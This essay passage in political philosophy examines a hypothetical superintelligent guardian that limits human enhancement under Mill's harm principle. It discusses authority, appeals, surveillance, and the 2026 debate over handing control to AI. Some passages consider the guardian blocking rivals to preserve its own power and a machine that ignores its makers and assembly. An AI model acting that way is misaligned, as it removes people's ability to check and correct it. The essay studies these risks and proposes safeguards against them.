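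A more radical upgrade is also harder to count as a harm to the later person. If it turns the young man into somebody else, that person would not have existed without it, so by the counterfactual baseline he is not worse off unless his life is worse than no life at all. Yet the change has to be that large for any harm to him to count as harm to another person.

Together these replies seem strong enough to show that the guardian should not block imprudent upgrades in general. Parfit's argument still has some force in the rare case where the later life would be so terrible that it would be better not to live it. Even then the guardian could try something milder than a ban, such as making sure that the older man can reverse the upgrade or get treatment for the pain.

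The closest case Mill discussed was a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law should treat the contract as void, because the man gives up all future use of his liberty, which was the reason for respecting his choice. He wrote that nobody can demand to be "free not to be free". An enhancement might have the same effect if it gave a worker perfect concentration but left her unable to disobey her employer. Mill was refusing to enforce a contract, and the guardian could likewise refuse to count her obedience as consent. It would let her have the enhancement but stop her employer from exploiting it. This would protect her later self without anyone having to decide whether that self is another person.

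### Better values as the price of a dangerous skill

The guardian might offer the teacher the biology skill on the condition that she also accept a treatment that makes her far more compassionate. This would apply Persson and Savulescu's suggestion that people pursue cognitive and moral enhancement together to a single person.

Demanding the treatment is not paternalistic in Dworkin's or Quong's sense, because the treatment is for other people's safety. It fits Shiffrin's definition much better, because what a person cares about is as clearly her own business as almost anything. Lara holds that forcing such a change on someone would be "an inadmissible paternalism", even if it were for her own sake, because she would lose her say in who she becomes.

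Whether the bargain forces anything on the teacher depends on what she would be entitled to without it, as it did for the surgeon whose employer told her to take a stimulant. If inspections would make her work safe, she is entitled to the skill as long as she accepts them, and a guardian that also sets a condition on her values is withholding something it owes her. If only the condition on her values would make her safe, the guardian could rightly refuse her the skill, and the bargain gives her an option she would not otherwise have.

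Lara doubts that consent removes the problem. A treatment that acts directly on the nervous system bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas people in therapy or education can think about each change as it happens and withdraw if they dislike it. A sudden change may also not fit the rest of a person's life story. Lara cites studies in which some people who had deep brain stimulation felt alienated from their new selves and became depressed. These are serious reasons for the teacher to decline the treatment. But if she knows about them and still prefers it to inspections, a guardian that withheld it for her sake would itself be paternalistic.

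Her approval afterwards would prove little, because the treatment would probably make her glad of it whether it made her more compassionate or more obedient to the guardian. The guardian should therefore agree on the terms with her beforehand and change as little as possible. An aversion to releasing pathogens would be enough, without changing her politics or her feelings about her neighbours. The aversion should also be removable if she gives up the skill.

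Lara's own proposal is an AI assistant that questions people as Socrates did and leaves the moral decision to them. The guardian could require a course of these conversations, much as a laboratory requires safety training. The teacher would still decide her own values. But the course would protect the public less, because someone planning an epidemic could give polite answers throughout without changing their plans.

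### Adults as children

A guardian could escape all these limits if no human counted as an adult. Mill exempted children from his principle, and compared with a superintelligence, even a professor of law may seem as unable to judge danger as a toddler.

The comparison weakens part of Mill's case. One of his main reasons for leaving people alone was that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought the strongest argument was that when the public interferes in private life, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly". Neither argument holds against a guardian that can predict exactly how an implant will feel to its owner, so Mill's case against such a guardian has to rest on his other arguments.

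Mill also had another argument. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. Better predictions do not refute this argument, and they do not affect the right that Groll describes. Competent people have that right even when a friend knows better, as Fatima's friend may well have about her hearing.

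Mill encountered the comparison with children in proposals to reduce the number of beer-houses so that workers would face less temptation. He replied that such a policy suited only a society that openly treated its workers "as children or savages" and restrained them to prepare them for freedom later. He thought nobody who valued freedom should accept that until every effort to educate the workers and govern them as free people had failed, and somebody had definitively proved that they could be governed only as children. He considered it absurd to suppose that anyone had made such efforts.

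This puts the burden of proof on the would-be parent, who must show that people cannot manage freedom even with good advice. Adults who meet Mill's test of responding to persuasion have already shown that they can. Ignoring a warning does not show that an adult fails this test, because she may have understood the risk and decided to take it.

The comparison with parents is also weak in that a good parent's authority is meant to end when the child grows up. Adults living under a superintelligence could hardly begin to catch up with it without enhancing themselves. If the guardian refused them enhancements because they were too simple to choose wisely, it would keep them simple and could refuse them for the same reason indefinitely.

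### Guidance that people have asked for

Developers of current AI systems face a more modest version of the problem, because they must decide when an AI may resist a user's wishes for the sake of that user's flourishing. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, argues that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, and that AI systems should also actively help people to live well. The paper calls the existing approach negative alignment. The guardian would follow an even narrower version of it, because the paper includes self-harm among the harms to prevent, and the guardian would have to leave self-harm to the person concerned.

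Laukkonen and colleagues warn that their programme could turn into paternalism if a system concealed its values and pushed users towards a limited set of goals while calling this benevolent. But they also do not want AI to satisfy every preference, appropriate or not. They propose letting users decide what kind of help they get. Some people may choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second arrangement "consented guidance", in contrast to "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the aims.

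Consent does make the difference under Dworkin's definition. Suppose the graduate tells an AI to refuse any upgrade she asks for after midnight. When it refuses, it carries out her own judgement, as the guardian does for racers who ask to be bound. Without her permission, the same refusal would be paternalistic even if she agreed that late-night upgrades were a bad idea. Begon reports a similar case from Shiffrin, in which someone hides cigarettes from a smoker who wants to quit but has not asked for this help.

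The arrangement gets awkward when she wants to cancel it at half past midnight. Mill thought that, outside money matters, people should perhaps always have at least some liberty to withdraw from an agreement. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time. Both were discussing agreements between people, but a time limit would work here too. The AI could hold her to her instruction until the morning and then do as she asks.

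Laukkonen and colleagues would give communities as well as individuals a say in what their AI systems pursue. Giving communities a say is harder to reconcile with the harm principle, because a majority that asks an AI to steer everyone towards its idea of a good life has consented only for itself. Mill thought the majority's opinion about conduct that concerns only the person himself was "quite as likely to be wrong as right". People who disagree would need to be able to choose another system, which is possible with an ordinary assistant but not with a single guardian that governs everybody. The guardian should therefore only give warnings, and leave any further guidance to separate AI systems that people can dismiss.

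## The guardian's authority to judge and enforce

Nobody could dismiss the guardian the way people can dismiss an AI assistant whose guidance they dislike. So even if all the guardian's decisions were correct, people could still ask what entitles it to impose them.

The guardian might be right that the teacher's laboratory needs inspecting without having the authority to inspect it. Suppose a retired judge catches a burglar, tries him in her living room and locks him in her cellar for as long as a court would have imprisoned him. The sentence is right, but she had no authority to impose it. Conversely, a court that convicts an innocent man after a fair trial had the authority to try him, even though its verdict is wrong.

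### What anyone may do to stop a crime

Mill thought that everybody has some right to prevent crime. In *On Liberty* he wrote that "even a private person" who sees somebody "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before the crime happens. This right does not depend on election or special wisdom, so a machine able to act on it would presumably have it too. When the man in Yudkowsky's example aims his laser at a house, the guardian may stop him for the same reason that a passer-by may knock a knife out of an attacker's hand.

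The word "evidently" limits this right. If the guardian restrains a man in March because it predicts that he will attack his brother in October, nobody else can see him preparing an attack, and he may not have thought of it yet. A passer-by who intervenes must also explain himself afterwards to the police, and perhaps to a court.

The right covers emergencies, not a system of rules. A man who sees his neighbour load a gun and set off towards a school may tackle him, but he may not make everyone on the street bring him their guns for inspection every year. Registers, waiting periods and limits on the number of persuaders all apply even to people who are not preparing a crime. Mill's remark therefore supports much of what the guardian does when it blocks an act, but not a licensing system for enhancement. The teacher's case requires such a system, because the guardian grants her the skill only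 if she accepts inspections.

### Authority as a service

On Joseph Raz's account, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by relying on her own judgement. For example, drivers at a busy junction want to get across without hitting anyone, and they manage this better by obeying the police officer directing traffic.

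The teacher already has an excellent reason not to start an epidemic, and the guardian knows far better than she does which experiments might start one. She should therefore obey its rules about seals and airlocks, even when she cannot see the point of a particular rule. If she reconsidered every rule, she would make the mistakes the rules are meant to prevent.

This kind of authority varies from person to person. Raz thought that government rules on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist, even though they bind everyone else. If a later upgrade made the teacher the guardian's equal on viruses, the guardian would lose most of its authority over her on that subject, though she might still need it to tell her what other laboratories were doing.

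Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Few people, for example, would let an official choose their spouse, even if the official had a better record than they did. Deciding what kind of mind to have seems just as personal, but deciding whether to expose strangers to a virus does not. On Raz's account, the guardian therefore has authority over the teacher's airlock, but not over whether biology is a good way for her to spend her retirement.

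The persuasion case is harder because a town may also have matters it should decide for itself, even if it decides them rather badly. The guardian might know that sixteen persuaders is the right limit, but the town could reasonably want to argue about the number. But if superhuman persuaders dominate that argument, the town is hardly deciding for itself. The guardian might then have authority to keep the debate open but not to settle it.

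### Knowing better and being in charge

The American political philosopher David Estlund argues that being right, or even knowing better than everyone else, does not give a person authority over others. A passenger may drive better than the bus driver, and everyone aboard might be safer if she took the wheel, but she has no right to order him out of his seat.

Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject. That usually rules out government by the wise, because reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. But the guardian might predict epidemics so well that no reasonable person doubted its skill. It could never build a similar record on whether the candidate in 51st place has been wronged, because no later event would prove it right. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger against the guardian's moral judgements than its factual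 ones. The objection also has little force in emergencies. The man with the laser cannot object that the guardian lacks authority over him, because anyone would have been entitled to stop him.

Mill distrusted people who claimed power because they were right. He described "the logic of persecutors" as the claim that "we may persecute others because we are right", while they must not persecute us because they are wrong. He was writing about religion, where both sides were certain and neither could prove its case. A guardian that relied on certainty about a disputed moral question would be making the same argument.

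### Power that people cannot check

Philosophers in the republican tradition, the source of Pettit's example of the slave with a kind master, raise a different objection. They hold that being free means not being at anyone's mercy. Sparrow makes this objection to the God Machine, whose methods could control people's motives in general. He concludes that in taking away people's freedom to do wrong, it "removes their freedom altogether".

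That goes too far, because people who may choose their work, their religion and their own minds are much freer than slaves whose master forbids all three, even if neither group can check the power above it. Sparrow himself thinks domination counts heavily against such a machine, but he does not rule out that it might be justified on balance, because the harms it prevents are so serious.

An unsigned essay, *The Solved World*, makes the same argument about a benevolent superintelligence. Even if it acted in perfect good faith, people would have "no meaningful standing to contest its decisions". The essay also argues that leaving some areas of life to human choice would not solve this, because those areas would be "enclosures" whose boundaries the AI had set. The essay is mainly about an AI that steers people towards the best outcomes, which the guardian does not do. But if the guardian alone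 decides what counts as harm, it too decides where everyone's freedom ends.

Republicans accept some forms of power. A police officer has power over a suspect, but laws define that power and a court can punish the officer for misusing it, whereas a slave has no such protection against a master. Whether the guardian dominates people therefore depends on whether they can challenge it and win.

### Choosing a theory of harm

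A guardian that enforces only the harm principle would still have to decide what counts as harm to others, because the principle is too vague to apply without interpretation. Robert Frank counts a rival's reduced chance of success as a harm, and Mill does not. The historical and counterfactual baselines often lead to opposite verdicts. Philosophers also disagree about whether an unwanted risk is a harm in itself, whether a distant future self counts as another person, and whether a simulated voter counts as a person. If each of these five disputes can go either way, a guardian could enforce any of 32 versions of the harm principle.

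The meaning of "harm" also shifts. Blackford, in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy*, describes research by the psychologist Nicholas Haslam, who in 2016 used the term "concept creep" for the spread of words such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" to new kinds of conduct and to milder cases. Blackford sees the same happening to "violence" and "harm". He accepts that some of these changes are improvements, since people now recognise cruelty to children that they used to overlook. A guardian that kept to the usage of 1859 would have missed these improvements, but one that followed ordinary usage would take away a little more freedom each time people used the word more loosely, without anyone having decided that it should.

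Blackford's main example is the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who supports a very wide freedom to change oneself. One principle holds that parents should select the child who can expect the best life, and Sorgner repeatedly describes this principle as violent. Blackford replies that a principle cannot physically attack anyone, and that telling parents they acted wrongly may be officious but is not violence. If the guardian used the word as Sorgner does, it might have to silence philosophers who defend the principle. Blackford concludes that people who want wide freedom need a narrow understanding of harm.

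His advice suits the guardian in most disputes. If the guardian reads "harm" too narrowly, people can often protect themselves in other ways, as when examiners make their own rules about enhanced memory, whereas nobody can disobey a reading that is too broad. But a narrow reading would be disastrous for anyone who cannot protect themselves. For example, if simulated people can suffer and the guardian decides that they do not count, nobody else can protect them.

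Blackford also quotes Isaiah Berlin, who wrote that where to draw the frontier between private life and public authority is "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling". People can haggle with a government because it needs their votes, taxes and cooperation. The guardian needs none of these, so people could haggle with it only if its makers had given them some power over it.

### A judge in its own case

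Some requests affect the guardian's own position. If an applicant wants to become as capable as the guardian, it has to judge how dangerous she is, and it has a reason of its own to find her dangerous. The guardian can stop every harmful act only while it is stronger than everybody else, so even if it cared only about preventing harm, it would see a rival as a threat to its work.

Suppose the guardian believes that a billion people would die if it stopped working, and that the applicant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling it. That amounts to a million expected deaths, not counting any harm she might do to others herself, and almost no benefit of her upgrade could outweigh them. If only a million people would in fact die without the guardian, the expected deaths would fall to a thousand. The verdict therefore depends on the guardian's estimate of its own usefulness, and only the guardian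 gains from a high estimate.

A guardian that refuses to enhance anyone who would come close to its own abilities is also harder to check, because it loses the critics best able to catch its mistakes. An ordinary person cannot tell whether a superintelligence is honest about the dangers of a virus, but somebody with a greatly enhanced mind might.

Courts have long held that nobody should be a judge in their own case, and the same rule could apply when the guardian wants to block a possible rival. It might first need the agreement of two other parties, which could be a separate AI built by different people and a panel of enhanced humans who already accept inspection. The separate AI might prefer humans to stay weak, and the panel might like being exclusive, but it is less likely that both would approve a refusal that suited only the guardian.

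This protection also lets more dangerous applicants through. Suppose each party, judging independently, wrongly clears one dangerous applicant in a hundred. If either party can prevent a block, about one in fifty will get through. That may be too many for an upgrade that could end in mass murder. If so, the guardian should be able to impose a temporary block while the two parties reconsider.

### An elected assembly and two permanent lists

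Harris asked how anyone could ensure that the God Machine's operations were "regulated, challenged, or even reviewed", as they could be in a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu, who quote his question, reply that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly. The assembly would decide whether the machine should permit or prevent borderline types of action. If people began to commit a permitted type of action more often, the case for preventing it would grow stronger.

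Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, would stay on a black list for ever, and others would stay on a white list. If the assembly were about to move any of these acts off its list, the machine would interfere. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by saying that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, and his party never won a majority in a free election, but Persson and Savulescu are right that an elected assembly can vote for atrocities.

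Constitutions already protect some rights from majority votes. Germany's forbids amendments that would undermine the protection of human dignity. If parliament passed such an amendment, the constitutional court could strike it down, but the members would still have made up their own minds. The God Machine works by changing people's minds, so it would presumably change theirs too. An assembly that had just voted to keep torture on the black list could not be sure that the decision was its own. The guardian should instead let the members vote, refuse to carry out the forbidden decision and tell them why.

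The rule about frequent acts would work for persuaders, because a town can count them and tighten its rules before too many arrive, but it would not work for engineered epidemics, because the first one could kill ten million people.

An enhancement that nobody foresaw would be a harder test. Imagine that two sisters use a new implant to join their minds, leaving instructions to end the link after a year. They become a single mind that runs both bodies and remembers both childhoods. When the year is up, that mind begs to go on living.

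Whether to cut the link depends on how many people there are, and the black list has no rule for counting them. If the joined mind is a new person, cutting the link kills an innocent person who has not consented, which the list permanently forbids. If the sisters are still there and cannot leave, keeping the link may wrong them just as badly.

Somebody therefore has to interpret the list. If the machine does, the assembly has no say over the new cases that matter most. If the assembly does, the list is much less permanent than it looks, because members who wanted to allow a killing could declare that the victim was not a person. Slave-owning societies did much the same to the people they enslaved.

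The permanent lists would be safer if they covered only acts that people already understand. When something new appears, the guardian could for a fixed period preserve whichever option is easier to reverse, while the assembly debates in public. In the sisters' case, that means leaving the link in place for a few more months, because cutting it might permanently destroy someone. The delay could be terrible for the sisters if they are trapped, which is a reason to keep it short.

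Majorities may also define harm to suit themselves. Mill complained that bad workmen, the majority in many trades, thought nobody should earn more through superior skill and sometimes used force to prevent it. An unenhanced majority might likewise vote that the law graduate's memory harmed them. Sparrow says that even if a democratic majority endorsed moral enhancement, the majority would still be imposing its view on the minority. The assembly should therefore need more than a bare majority to add to the list of harms, and it should never be able to remove protection from only one group.

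None of this helps if the guardian ignores the assembly, which could object but could not make it stop. Harris argues that a God Machine would have to think for itself, so nobody could count on it to follow its makers' programme. He imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and then engineering all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

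Review therefore limits the guardian only as far as the guardian is willing to obey, and its makers would have to secure that willingness before giving it power. A strict republican might say that people would still be at its mercy, like slaves whose master has promised to obey a court. The comparison is weaker if the guardian cannot disobey, since the assembly would then control it. But people would find it very hard to confirm from the outside that the guardian cannot disobey.

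### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

A person can challenge the guardian's decision to block an enhancement only if she knows about it. If the guardian secretly made an implant fail, its owner would blame the surgeon instead of challenging the guardian.

Besides telling people what it has done, the guardian should say whom the enhancement would harm, why nothing milder would work and what would change its mind. The teacher could act on "your laboratory has no second airlock", but not on "you are a danger to the public". Sometimes giving the full reason will be dangerous, because explaining why a skill is risky could reveal how to make a pathogen. British courts deal with a similar problem in some national security cases by letting a security-cleared lawyer see the secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. The guardian could allow the teacher a similar representative. She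 would have to trust a stranger, but that is better than having no one to represent her.

The people who hear an appeal can check whether the guardian has treated similar applicants alike and whether the setback it describes is a harm or only a loss. They can do this without understanding virology as well as the guardian does.

The reviewers can also test some of the guardian's predictions. Suppose the guardian blocks an upgrade that lets people imitate any voice, because it expects one owner in ten to use it for small frauds. The reviewers could give the upgrade to 50 randomly chosen applicants for a year and compensate any victims. If the guardian were right, the chance that none of the 50 committed a fraud would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200, so a year without frauds would be strong evidence against its prediction. The reviewers could not test predictions about epidemics this way, which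 is a serious limit because those predictions justify the harshest blocks.

Expiry dates help people who never appeal. If every block lapsed unless the guardian renewed it with fresh reasons, nobody would stay blocked because of a danger that a new vaccine had removed years before. But each review also risks clearing someone dangerous. If a million harmless people and a thousand dangerous ones were blocked, and each review cleared half of the harmless people and one in a hundred of the dangerous ones, the first review would clear 500,000 harmless people and ten dangerous ones.

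| Reviews over ten years | Harmless people still blocked | Dangerous people released |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | About 1,000 | About 96 |
| Every five years | 250,000 | About 20 |

For the voice upgrade, yearly reviews are clearly better, because freeing nearly everyone else matters much more than the harm 96 petty swindlers would do. For the biology skill, 96 killers could be a catastrophe, so long terms are easier to justify, particularly if applicants can get the skill sooner by accepting inspections. The guardian should not set the terms itself, since it could make a permanent ban look temporary by renewing it automatically.

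### Who sees what the guardian sees

To enforce the harm principle, the guardian has to watch people, and whoever controls its records would have great power over them. Sorgner has proposed a real system that raises this problem. As Blackford describes it, every citizen would have an implanted chip that sent detailed information about their body to a central government database. Researchers would use the data to find ways to keep people healthy for longer. Sorgner expects an "internet panopticon" of some kind to come in any case, and knows that it could lead to totalitarian rule.

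One of the two safeguards he suggests is to make society so tolerant that people have little reason to hide anything, since he thinks they want privacy mainly because they fear punishment or disapproval. Blackford doubts that tolerance could spread as fast as the technology, and adds that a person may want to conceal an illness or a period of unemployment without having done anything wrong. Blackford also retells Milan Kundera's story of the Czech writer Jan Procházka, whose private conversations the police secretly recorded and broadcast in the early 1970s. Procházka had told silly jokes and been rude about his friends, as people do in private, and the broadcasts ruined his reputation for a while.

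Sorgner's other safeguard is to let only algorithms examine the data, except in emergencies. Blackford finds this more plausible, because people need not feel ashamed in front of a program that has no feelings and no wish to embarrass them. This is less reassuring when a superintelligence examines the data, because it could draw conclusions about people that no human clerk would reach. Blackford observes that an algorithm might be more frightening for that reason.

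He also sees no obvious limit to later uses of the data. A government might first search it for murderers, then for people with suspicious sympathies, and then for their friends. The guardian's inspections of laboratories could expand in the same way. To avoid this, the guardian could keep only the records it needs to prevent a named harm, delete them after a fixed time, and refuse to let any government search them. Reviewers would still need some records to judge an appeal, so the person appealing could choose to release her own.

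Sorgner would make the chips compulsory, comparing them to vaccinations. Blackford replies that this is hard to reconcile with Sorgner's devotion to freedom, although he concedes that even Mill allowed society to compel people to do some things for others, such as giving evidence in court. But compulsory chips go further than compelled testimony, which is limited to one case, because they would transmit data about people all day whether or not anyone suspects a crime. The guardian would find it much harder to justify monitoring everybody like this than inspecting the teacher, who asked for a dangerous capability.

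### The dispute of November 2026

Nobody has built a guardian, but in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. She also cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

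Rival executives argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they built. Axios stood by its report.

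The stated positions are close, and commentators have argued mostly about whether to believe them. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found Amodei's denial consistent with his public record, but thought no company had a better plan than a handover if it went on to build superintelligence. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

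Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task fits the guardian's powers fairly well. Stopping a man with a knife is a task that a private person could do, but deciding who may enhance themselves and on what terms is a form of governing. By Amodei's standard, the guardian could make those decisions only under democratic control. In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) finds it hard to see where the consent of most of humanity would come into a handover.

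OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his colleagues published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A strict limit would rule out the guardian, which would have to be far more capable than everyone else to be able to stop any act it chose. People could also narrow the gap by enhancing themselves. Mills reports that Elon Musk has backed technology that would boost the human brain with machine computation so that people keep an advantage. A guardian that wanted to stay the strongest would be most tempted to block this kind of upgrade.
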